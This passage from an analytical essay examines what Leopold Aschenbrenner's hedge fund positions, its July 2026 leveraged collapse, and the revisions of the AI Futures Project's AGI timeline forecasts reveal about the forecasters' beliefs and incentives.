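| March 2026 | $13.7 billion | $3.8 billion | Put options on a chip-industry fund, Nvidia and Oracle |

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value if the share rises. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value if the share falls. CoreWeave rents out AI computing power, and Bloom Energy makes fuel cells that can supply electricity on site. From 2025 the fund also invested in SanDisk, which makes flash memory, and in bitcoin miners such as Core Scientific, IREN and Riot, which were converting their sites to AI. By March 2026 it owned $724 million of SanDisk.

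The filing for March 2026 caused a stir because it listed about $8.5 billion of put options, nearly all on chip companies and other suppliers of AI hardware. Arkolith's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* explains that managers report an option at its notional value, which is the value of the shares it refers to, so the $8.5 billion is not what the fund paid.

The Nvidia puts, for example, covered 9 million shares worth $1.57 billion, or about $174 a share. Suppose the puts let the fund sell at $150 a share and cost $8 a share. The fund would have paid $72 million, the most it could lose. If Nvidia fell 10% and stayed there, the puts would expire worthless, whereas a direct bet against $1.57 billion of shares would have made $157 million. The filings don't include the selling price or the expiry date, so outsiders can't tell how large a bet the puts were.

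Notional values also make the total misleading. It rose by $8.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and new puts account for more than the whole increase. Arkolith also counts $1.4 billion of calls. The shares alone come to about $3.8 billion, slightly less than three months earlier. *Every Position* nevertheless reports that Aschenbrenner more than doubled the size of his book that quarter, and attributes the growth to new money and rising prices.

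Much of the fund's portfolio doesn't appear in the filings, which could easily mislead readers. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) reported that the fund held shares in the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, a private stake in the AI company Anthropic, and bets against software companies such as Adobe. In March 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) concluded that the fund was betting mainly on electricity and computing capacity rather than on companies that build AI models. A few months later, Barchart, relaying The Wall Street Journal, listed Anthropic among the fund's largest positions.

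### What has to happen for the bets to pay

The shares in power producers make money if data centres' demand for electricity grows faster than supply and other investors haven't already allowed for that. A data centre uses as much power running chatbots as it would running AI systems that do research.

Bitcoin miners own sites with large connections to the electricity grid, and the fund is betting that AI companies will rent these sites instead of waiting years for their own. By October 2025 it owned 9.4% of Core Scientific. If power became easy to get, the miners could lose their advantage even if AGI arrived in 2027.

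The Intel options gained value for reasons even less related to AGI. The fund reported calls on the same 20.2 million shares in all four quarterly filings for 2025. Intel's shares rose after the US government invested in the company and Nvidia bought a $5 billion stake. The values in the filings imply a share price of about $23 in March and $37 in December. Aschenbrenner may have foreseen that the US government would want an American chip maker to survive, but an investor could have made the same bet without expecting AGI soon.

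Memory makers do well when orders exceed what their factories can produce. These shortages usually don't last, because high prices encourage the companies to build more factories, so an investor has to be right about the next year or two.

The bets against software companies depend more directly on what AI can do, because they pay off if customers or investors decide that it can replace what those companies sell. The fund also had a put on Infosys, an Indian company that sells programming and other computer services. But AI that was only good at programming, or widespread fear of it, could make these bets pay off. The stake in Anthropic is probably the closest the fund came to a bet on AGI itself, and even that could become more valuable just because Anthropic's sales grew. The positions tied most closely to AI's abilities are therefore mostly missing from a 13F.

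Most of these bets require companies to keep spending heavily on AI for the next few years, and to spend more than the market expects. None requires AGI by a particular date. *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026) quotes the firm's premise from its website, that AI will be "the dominant driver of global market returns over the next decade". Many people who don't expect AGI in that decade could accept this premise.

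The put options on chip companies don't show that Aschenbrenner had changed his mind about AGI either. Suppose he gives it a 30% chance of arriving by 2028, and thinks a chip maker's shares will be worth $300 if it does and $50 if it doesn't. On average he expects them to be worth $125, so he should buy at $100. If enthusiastic investors push the price up to $200, he should bet against the shares, even though his belief about AGI is the same. Someone who gives AGI only a 10% chance expects $75, and should buy at $60. A trade shows how an investor's estimate compares with the market price, so we need to know a lot about the price before we can infer anything about the timeline.

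He might also have bought the puts as insurance. A general fall in AI shares would hurt nearly everything else he owned, and the puts would offset some of the loss. Or he may have thought that a power shortage would delay data centres and leave chip makers with fewer orders. *Every Position* quotes one analyst who suggested that Aschenbrenner "may have just called the top". The filing is equally consistent with all three explanations.

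### Talking his book

Talking one's book means publicly promoting a view that would raise the value of investments one already holds. Aschenbrenner published his essay about five months before the fund took its first money, so he can't have been promoting the fund's holdings. He may have owned shares himself, since his hint about Nvidia and TSMC said that people with situational awareness had "bought much lower than you".

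Aschenbrenner did already have an investment firm to promote. His announcement of *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* on his personal website begins, "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI," which is also what a fund manager would want potential clients to believe. The same month, he told Patel that he and his colleagues would have far more situational awareness than the people who manage money in New York. A week after the fund notified the SEC that it would be selling stakes, he discussed the essay at Stanford. The event page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), repeated his line about 2027.

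The essay was therefore good advertising, but there is evidence that Aschenbrenner already believed it. A former OpenAI employee told Goldman that he had previewed some of its themes in a talk to the whole company. Some former colleagues suspected that he had been preparing the fund while still at OpenAI. That would make him look calculating, but people do plan businesses around their beliefs.

His disclosed investments also count against the cruder charge that he talked up shares to profit from them. The essay named Nvidia and TSMC, but neither was among the six holdings in the first filing. They first appeared in September 2025, when the fund held puts on both. The fund could have owned them earlier through swaps, or sold them before the end of the quarter, but nothing in the filings suggests it made its money by getting readers to buy the shares he named.

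Since then he has been able to move markets without saying anything. In January 2025 many investors sold AI shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model. A major technology fund reportedly held off selling after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." *Das nächste KI-Wunderkind* (Pucker, 2026) described a personality cult around him, with investors worldwide following his fund's purchases. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that online followers searched the fund's filings for clues about which AI shares to buy.

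Because of this attention, the filings work somewhat like an investor publicly promoting his own holdings. If followers buy shares in a small bitcoin miner because the fund owns it, the price goes up and the fund gains. But Aschenbrenner can't choose whether to file, and the law requires him to disclose puts that might embarrass a promoter of AI. That makes the filings more trustworthy than an interview, though less current. When the public saw the puts on 18 May 2026, the information was seven weeks old and chip shares had already risen sharply.

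He has said less to reporters. He declined to comment for Goldman's 2025 profile, and his firm didn't respond to questions from CNBC and Fortune in July 2026, the month the fund lost most of its value. Outsiders can't tell from a list of his shares whether he still thinks AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible.

### Ties to Anthropic

The fund owned part of Anthropic by August 2025, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. It was trying to sell some or all of the stake when it ran short of cash in July 2026.

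Aschenbrenner also has close personal ties to the company. At the end of that month he married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They had met while working for FTX's charitable arm. In June 2024, the month he published his essay, Balwit wrote that because of AGI, the next five years might be the last in which she worked. Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher who defended the fund to Goldman, used to be Aschenbrenner's roommate. Aschenbrenner hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and shared an office with Patel, according to Fortune (2026). In his essay, he thanks Balwit, Douglas and Patel for "formative discussions".

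His friendships are a reason to expect his attention to be selective, and they make it harder for him to change his mind. If he came to think AGI was decades away, he would be disagreeing with his wife and many of his friends about their work. The friendships aren't evidence that anyone passed him confidential information.

The stake also affects how much weight to give his friends' opinions of him. When Douglas told Goldman in October 2025 that Aschenbrenner was putting his money where his mouth was, some of that money was invested in Douglas's employer.

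## What do the fund's gains and losses say about AGI timelines?

Situational Awareness reportedly gained 47% in the first half of 2025 and finished the year up roughly 200%. It gained about 270% in the first five months of 2026, which brought its return since launch to more than 1,000% after fees, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*. These figures are consistent, since $100 invested at the start of 2025 would have grown to about $300 by the end of that year and $1,110 by the end of May 2026.

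The fund did even better in June. AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) cites an investor letter reporting a 439% gain for the first half of 2026, so the fund must have made about 46% in June alone. It then lost 67% in July.

Long before the collapse, people disagreed about what the profits meant. Fortune (2025) reported that some thought Aschenbrenner was a rare genius, while several of his former OpenAI colleagues thought he was a lucky novice.

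### The collapse

At the end of June, the fund reported about $11 billion in the memory chip makers Micron and SanDisk, roughly a quarter of its net assets, and it had cut its put options on Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, according to 张 in *爆仓前最后一个月，“AI股神”加仓美光、闪迪*.

Then traders began to doubt that the spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Micron fell 29% during July and SanDisk fell 47%. Chip shares had their worst month since 2002, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). The broader S&P 500 stayed near its record high, but a Morgan Stanley index that tracks recently rising shares fell 17.4% in four trading days, its worst four-day fall ever (BigGo Finance, *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%*, 2026).

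On 24 July Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors that the fall was a buying opportunity and suggested it was a good time to add money, according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026).

His bets against other companies should have reduced the fund's losses, but they added to them. When investors lost their enthusiasm for AI, his hardware shares fell, while the software and outsourcing companies he had bet against rose 30% to 50%, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese report on his next quarterly letter. He had also bet against Micron to offset the risk of owning two other memory makers, SK Hynix and Kioxia, but Micron fell much less than they did. This seems to conflict with the Micron holding in the June filing. A 13F leaves out short sales, so the fund may have bet both for and against Micron, or it may have switched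 in July.

The banks that had lent to the fund, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, then made margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when the assets behind a loan lose value. Aschenbrenner sold shares to meet them, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what he owned and bet against it, expecting he would have to sell. They relied on rumours that he was offering his Anthropic stake and on odd movements in the options market, according to Globes' *צדו אותו* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run.

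He tried to raise $3.5 billion by selling Anthropic shares to a group that included Sequoia and Greenoaks, but the deal fell through. Before the market opened on 30 July, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm Citadel bought most of the public portfolio at more than 10% below its market value. 雪豹财经社's *天才交易员，倒在黎明前* (2026) puts the portfolio at about $16 billion. Citadel's main fund was up about 0.45% for July before the final week and finished the month up 5.9%, mostly because of the purchase. AI shares rebounded strongly the day after the sale, according to 虎嗅网's *24岁“AI先知”陨落，基金享年两岁* (2026).

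Aschenbrenner used the cash to repay his lenders. About $10 billion remained, mostly in private companies. He told investors that the fund had no more debt or short positions and was still up 80% for the year.

### How much had he borrowed?

Roytburg, citing the Journal, reports that the fund borrowed $3 to $4 for every $1 of its own capital. An investor with $1 of capital and $3 of debt owns $4 of shares, and loses the entire $1 if the shares fall 25%.

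He is in trouble well before that. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $3.60, he still owes $3, and his own stake is down to 60 cents. He now holds six dollars of shares for each dollar of his own, instead of four. If his bank insists on four, he has to sell a third of his shares to cut his holdings to $2.40. When other people own the same shares on the same terms, or know that he must sell, his sales can easily cause the next 10% fall.

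Aschenbrenner gave lower figures in his letter of November 2026. According to 晓静, he said the fund had held investments worth about 1.6 times its capital and short positions about equal to its capital. Those figures are enough to explain the loss. If the investments fell 30% on average and the shares it had shorted rose 19%, the fund would have lost 48% of its capital on the investments and 19% on the short positions, or 67% in all. If the fund had held four dollars of unhedged shares for each dollar of capital, it would have lost all its capital after a 30% fall.

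Both accounts could be true if the higher figure describes only the part of the fund that dealt with the banks. Suppose the fund had put 30 cents of each dollar of capital into private companies. The other 70 cents would have supported $1.30 of listed shares and $1 of short positions, which together are 3.3 times that 70 cents. This is a guess, but it would explain why people who saw the brokerage accounts were more alarmed than people who read the letter.

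### Who earned the 1,000%?

If the fund was up 80% for the year after losing 67% in a month, it must have been up about 445% before the loss (1.80 / 0.33 ≈ 5.45). That matches the reported 439%, allowing for rounding. By the end of September it was up 88.5% for the year and down 65% for the third quarter (Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*), so it had gained about 6% since July.

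What an investor actually earned depended almost entirely on when he joined.

| Joined at | Value of $100 on 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $566 |
| Middle of 2025 | $385 |
| Start of 2026 | $189 |
| End of May 2026 | $51 |
| End of June 2026 | $35 |

These are rough figures calculated from the returns above, and most of the money was in the lower rows. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fund started in November 2024 with just over $100 million and had more than $4 billion at the start of 2026. Tripling $100 million gives only $300 million, so over nine tenths of the $4 billion came from people who joined during 2025. A 439% gain over the next six months turns $4 billion into about $22 billion, but the fund had nearly $40 billion by the end of June, so about $18 billion belonged to newer investors.

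If the newer investors all joined at the end of May, they put in about $12.6 billion and had $6.4 billion left in September. That loss of $6.2 billion is much larger than the $3.5 billion the earlier investors had made since January, so the fund's clients as a group would have lost money in a period when the fund reported a gain of 88.5%. The dates of the newer investors' deposits are not public, and these investors did better if they joined earlier in the year. One client, the trading firm Jane Street, lost $15 billion in July, much of it through its investment in Situational Awareness, according to Globes' *ענקית מסחר חשאית הפסידה 15 מיליארד דולר בחודש אחד* (2026).

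The late arrivals also explain most of the disagreement about how big the fund became. Hedgeweek's figure of more than $20 billion dates from June, when the latest returns ran to May. ynet's *ההימור על בום ה-AI הסתבך* (2026) gives a higher figure of $45 billion for the start of July. Both seem to count only investors' own money, not assets bought with loans, because if $11 billion was a quarter of net assets, the total was about $44 billion. But the figures still don't quite match. Losing 67% of $45 billion leaves $15 billion, not $10 billion, and on 30 July Faber was still describing a $24 billion fund. Losing 67% of the nearly $40 billion the fund had at the end of June leaves about $13 billion, which is closer to $10 billion.

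### Starting again

Stanciuc reported on 6 August that the fund had resumed investing with a $400 million bet. By 30 September it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing power, along with smaller stakes in IREN and other bitcoin miners, and call options on SanDisk, Nebius and Bloom Energy (Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*).

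AI shares fell sharply again in October. SharonAI lost 58%, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%. If the fund kept its whole SharonAI stake through the month, it lost about $255 million on it, or 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. That would be a substantial loss, but far smaller than July's. Outsiders can't tell whether the fund kept the stake, because the filing covers only the last day of September.

In November, Hedgeweek, citing the Financial Times, reported that Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with banks and investors. The talks covered borrowing again and perhaps raising new money in 2027. JPMorgan had withdrawn its credit after the crisis. The firm had grown from eight employees in a June filing to about 30, and was looking for a chief risk officer.

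Aschenbrenner's letter, dated 24 November, was more cautious. He said the fund wasn't taking new money for now and might one day borrow again at lower levels, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). He summed up his new policy as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." Anthropic, still his largest position, had sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each. A week later they traded as low as $73.85.

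### What a return can test

The fund's return depended on how fast AI advanced, but also on which companies Aschenbrenner chose, how much of that progress other investors had already priced in, how much he borrowed, and luck. An outsider who sees only the total return can't tell which of these caused it.

The choice of companies alone could explain the fund's gains in the first half of 2026. 雪豹财经社 reports that SanDisk rose 558% and Micron 297% in those six months, while the main index of chip shares rose 65%. An investor who split their money equally between SanDisk and Micron in January, without borrowing, would have made about 427%, nearly as much as Situational Awareness. Expecting a shortage of memory chips would have been enough reason to make that investment, without any opinion about AGI.

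Luck is harder to measure because the fund's good months weren't independent. Nearly all its positions gained when investors became more enthusiastic about AI, so 18 months of profit is closer to one long bet than to 18 separate ones. Selection is also a problem, because magazines profile the managers who do well. If 200 managers each had a 1% chance of such a run by luck alone, about two of them would have one.

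Borrowing also makes gains and losses harder to interpret, because an investor can be right about a company and still lose everything. Suppose a share costs $100, falls to $70, and then rises to $200. An investor who used only his own money doubles it. An investor who borrowed three dollars for each of his own has nothing left once the price reaches $75, and gets nothing from the later rise. Both were right about the company, but the borrower was also betting that the price would never fall by a quarter before it rose, and a forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2028 is almost no help in predicting that. Elon Musk made a similar point about the November letter, according to 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). He thought Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence but that the timing of investments matters enormously when prices swing so much.

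AI was doing very well in the months around the fund's collapse, so the fund's value in July was a misleading measure of progress towards AGI. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research, according to 晓静. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second. Days after the sale to Citadel, S&P Global (2026) reported that SK Hynix, whose shares contributed to the collapse, had earned more than 13 times as much in its latest quarter as a year before.

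The fall in share prices reflected real doubt about whether companies would earn back what they were spending. But AI could become as capable as Aschenbrenner expects and the data centres could still be a poor investment, if competition drives prices down or too many companies build at once.

### Did the profits confirm the essay?

The fund's profits are some evidence for part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. His essay predicted shortages of power and fast memory that share prices didn't yet reflect, and he then bet on them. The memory shortage did come, and according to 晓静, SK Hynix rose from about 180,000 won a share when the fund first bought it to about 2.92 million, roughly 16 times as much.

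His defenders can go further and argue that companies wouldn't have kept spending on this scale if the models had stopped improving or customers hadn't wanted them. Many sceptics in 2024 expected one or the other to happen. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. That growth is what one would expect on the way to AGI, and it is at least some evidence against the view that language models were a fad.

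I think this argument is good, but it supports only the claim that there is an AI boom, and the fund's profit adds almost no evidence for that.

Suppose a hardware boom by 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if AGI was coming by 2028 and a 50% chance if it wasn't. Seeing the boom would then raise a 40% probability of AGI by 2028 to about 55%. But anyone could see the boom in the chip makers' accounts and the labs' revenue. Someone who already knew about it shouldn't change their estimate again on learning that a particular fund made money from it, because a fund that owned chip makers' shares would have profited whether or not AGI was coming.

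The 50% figure also favors Aschenbrenner's argument. Investors have put large sums into railways and the internet, and someone who expected AI to be as important as the internet, even without AGI, would have predicted a boom with some confidence. With 75% instead of 50%, the boom raises the probability only from 40% to 44%.

The fund's gains and losses also don't test the most doubtful step in the essay, from more computing power to AI that can do a researcher's job. A shortage of memory chips shows that companies are buying computers, but not that those computers will produce such AI. METR's measurements are directly relevant to that step, and they don't depend on the fund.

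### Overconfidence, or other people's money?

We may learn more from the collapse about Aschenbrenner as a forecaster than about AGI. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly." The Kelly criterion gives the bet size that makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run, if his probabilities are right. On an even-money bet, a gambler with a 70% chance of winning should stake 40% of his money, and one with a 55% chance should stake 10%.

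If the bettor thinks his chance of winning is 70% when it is really 55%, he will stake 40% of his money each time and lose about 4% of it per bet in the long run, even though every bet is in his favour. So an investor can be right about the direction of AI and still ruin himself by being too sure of it. If Aschenbrenner was too sure about share prices, which he could watch every day, he may also be too sure about the date of superintelligence, where he gets much less feedback. He conceded some of this in November, when he wrote that the firm had learned "how wrong we could be".

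But the size of his bets may not have matched his confidence, because most of the money belonged to clients, which gave him a reason to borrow more than he would have with only his own money at stake. Borrowing also meant that lenders could demand cash within a day, even though many of his clients had agreed to wait for years. Without debt, an investor who expected AGI in 2027 could hold his investments through a bad July.

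Debt also gives a manager a reason to sound confident. New deposits in the last week of July would have helped the fund meet its margin calls, so when Aschenbrenner told clients it was a good time to add money, he may have believed it, needed the money, or both. He could hardly have written that AI shares might fall much further, because his lenders and rivals would have acted on it at once.

The loss has changed his incentives again. Hedge funds usually take a share of profits only when an investor's holding exceeds its previous peak. If Situational Awareness follows this custom, clients who joined at the end of June will owe no such fee until the fund has gained about 186% from its September level. If its share is 20% and it gains 50% next year, it would earn $100 million on each $1 billion of new money and nothing on the money from June. He would then have a strong reason to seek new investors,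 and a forecast of superintelligence in 2028 would be a good way to interest them.

The fund's gain of more than 1,000% and loss of 65% seem to have hardly changed Aschenbrenner's forecast. In 2024 he thought AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, with superintelligence following by the end of the decade. In the November letter he expects superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. He also predicts that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, will fully automate 95% of the company's research and development by November 2027, though 凤凰网 reports that he admits the curve behind this prediction is an assumption and not fitted to data. Keeping his dates is reasonable if he thinks, correctly, that his returns are poor evidence about AGI, but a manager who couldn't change his mind without harming his fund would have published much the same dates.

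## Has the AI Futures Project's forecast followed the evidence or its incentives?

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company required departing employees to sign a promise not to disparage it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. He refused and expected to lose his shares, which were reportedly worth about $2 million. On LessWrong, he estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

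After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he hadn't known about it, Getahun reported for Business Insider. OpenAI then wrote to former employees to say that it would not cancel their shares, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo confirmed that he still had his.

He refused before he knew any of this, so the reversal doesn't weaken the evidence that he was sincere. But if he kept his shares, it gave him a financial reason to hope for rapid progress. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when he left and $500 billion in October 2025, so $2 million in shares would have grown to about $12.5 million, ignoring any dilution. However, he campaigns for AI companies to slow down, which would make the shares worth less if it worked.

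The refusal is good evidence that he valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI. He wrote on LessWrong that he wanted to keep that freedom, although he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. He still couldn't reveal what he had learned at work, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is much weaker evidence about his timeline. Someone who distrusted OpenAI's leaders and expected AGI in 2045 could have refused for the same reason. Expecting AGI soon makes it more urgent to speak up, but it can also make money more urgent. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote, "I expect to need the money sometime in the next 3 years", because he thought there was an even chance of AGI by then. He had also already publicly given 2027 as his median, so his readers learned nothing new about his dates from his refusal.

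### From forecasting to advocacy

Kokotajlo formally set up the nonprofit in October 2024, originally as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. Its small team includes Eli Lifland, who has co-written most of its forecasts and, according to Astral Codex Ten, held first place in a RAND forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead also work on its scenarios and models. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*.

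If the project employs ten people at a total cost of $200,000 each a year, the $4.5 million it reported in September 2025 will last a little over two years. It will therefore have to persuade its donors to give again before anyone can check most of its forecasts.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote in *AI 2027* (April 2025) that their goal was predictive accuracy and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". They also planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. For the next year, the AI Futures Project mostly published forecasting models and checked its own predictions.

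The AI Futures Project now advocates policies too. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments slow AI development, make the labs more open about their work, and spread power among more companies and countries. It proposed American regulations in August, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, according to the project's list of posts. In November it published a forecast and called for an industry-wide pause, to be followed by an international agreement.

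An early AGI date helps advocates of a pause, because few politicians will hurry to prepare for AGI if they expect it in 2045. Advocacy also takes staff time away from forecasting. The team didn't publish its second-quarter forecast until mid-August, partly because it had been rushing to finish *Plan A*.

### Attention, donors and reputation

Vivid forecasts attract attention, which brings in some money. On the AI Futures Project's page at the donation site Every.org, one donor thanks Kokotajlo for appearing on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. But small gifts like this matter much less to the project than the money it gets from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from one large individual donor. These two funders presumably think that AI may soon be dangerous, and they would have less reason to support a team that had come to expect AGI in 2060. They also have reason to want accurate forecasts,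 because few people would listen to a team known for getting things wrong.

Kokotajlo's reputation should push him towards accuracy. People took *AI 2027* seriously largely because *What 2026 Looks Like* had held up well, and he would lose that advantage if his next predictions failed. He also publishes probabilities and dates, which makes his errors easy to spot. But like other forecasters, he can gain from standing out.

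Moving a date later can also attract attention. When the project published a model with later dates in December 2025, The Guardian ran a headline saying that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The project's blog post about that model got 188 likes, compared with 165 for the April 2026 post that moved the dates earlier and 117 for the August post, which hardly changed them. These numbers are small and the posts covered different things, but they aren't evidence that the blog's readers dislike later dates. Readers may just be more interested when the forecast changes.

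### The record since April 2025

The project forecasts several milestones, and journalists have often confused them. Its first models predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder it adopted later. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project also calls this AGI, although it requires more than ordinary human ability at those tasks.

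The dates in the table are medians unless it gives a probability.

| | April 2025 | December 2025 to January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full coding automation, the project's models | 2027 and 2028 | About 3 to 5 years later | – | – | – |
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Slightly earlier | – |
| Automated Coder, Lifland | – | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Slightly earlier | – |
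| Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo | – | – | – | End of 2028 | Likely in 2027 |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | – | 35–65% before 2028 (range for the team) |
| TED-AI, Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | – | 35–65% before 2028 (range for the team) |

The first row compares two slightly different milestones, because the April 2025 models predicted when the superhuman coder would arrive. Lifland's own forecast also differed from the models'. His median for the superhuman coder in April 2025 was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes in the models.

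Kokotajlo's forecasts of early AGI predate the AI Futures Project. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2029 in August 2021. It reached 2027 at the end of 2022, while he was at OpenAI. These figures are rough, since the team inferred some of them from a single probability and others refer to slightly different milestones. Still, his median had dropped by about 40 years by the time he joined OpenAI, and it was already 2027 when he founded the project. Running the project can't have caused those changes, though it could have made him slower to move away from 2027.

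### Why the dates moved later

In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028. He said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would reach top scores on a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for the differences between those tasks and a real programmer's job. Kokotajlo suspected he found the argument convincing because he had already noticed a slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

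By August his median was the end of 2029, and in November he was telling people "around 2030", because progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

Criticism of the project's models also contributed to the change. In mid-2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the models behind *AI 2027*. One model extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The team gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of this horizon would be faster than the last.

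A forecast can depend more on whether progress is assumed to speed up than on how capable AI is today. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks and has to reach tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours. That requires about 11 doublings, which take 55 months at a constant five months each. Starting from one-minute tasks would require about 17 doublings and take 85 months, or 30 months longer. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, starting from one hour takes about 34 months and starting from one minute takes about 42. The gap shrinks to less than eight months because even infinitely many doublings would take only 50 months in total.

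There is a reasonable argument for assuming some acceleration. People can work on projects of almost any length, so AI that could fully replace them would need to do the same, and a time horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes unlimited. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year one. But this doesn't establish how quickly the doublings should speed up, or when.

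In its reply, the team dropped an argument for acceleration that relied on differences between labs' released and internal models. It defended its disputed guess at the highest score AI could reach on a benchmark, because it thought guessing was better than leaving the ceiling out. It also apologised for posting a graph on social media that did not show a typical result of its model. The curve rose too fast, which made AGI look closer, but a single mistake is weak evidence that the team wanted that effect.

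In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that everyone agreed titotal's critique was of high quality, and praised titotal for letting the team respond. The critique also seems to have influenced the forecast. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and "downlift", evidence that AI tools could make programmers slower.

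The project replaced its old models with a new one on 31 December 2025. The new model's dates for full coding automation were about three to five years later than the old models', probably in large part because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also tried a much simpler method, extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The team gave this method some weight but preferred to extrapolate what AI could do.

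Several newspapers then exaggerated the change. According to the AI Futures Project's clarification, The Guardian, The Independent and the Daily Mirror compared 2027, the team's earlier most likely year, with the new model's result with every input set to its median. They also credited Kokotajlo with dates on the model's website that came from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's own median date for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025.

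The project accepted some responsibility, because it had not reported its old medians prominently. It added a note to the scenario's introduction only in November 2025, explaining that its medians were later than 2027. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He defended describing one future in detail, even if that future was unlikely, because a vague story is more likely to come true but gives readers less to examine. That defence is fair, although readers were always going to remember the year 2027.

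### Why they moved earlier again

The project's April 2026 update moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project cited METR's improved measurements of time horizons and its tests of new models, and said Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also been so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

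That last change was a personal judgement. Cutting the requirement to a third saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. By this rough calculation, about a third of his change came from his impression of one model, and most of the rest came from measured progress. The team also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying, in public and in private, that AI would soon automate their work, though it acknowledged that many other researchers disagreed.

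In August the team added a new method based on coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

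Other plausible inputs give dates at least two years apart, so the forecast depends on the forecaster's judgement. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, and the team's adjusted estimate of the doubling time from Anthropic's surveys was 3.5 months. With these figures, the same calculation gives spring 2027. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, and keeping the five-month doubling time gives spring 2029. The survey figures may be too high, while METR thinks its own were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

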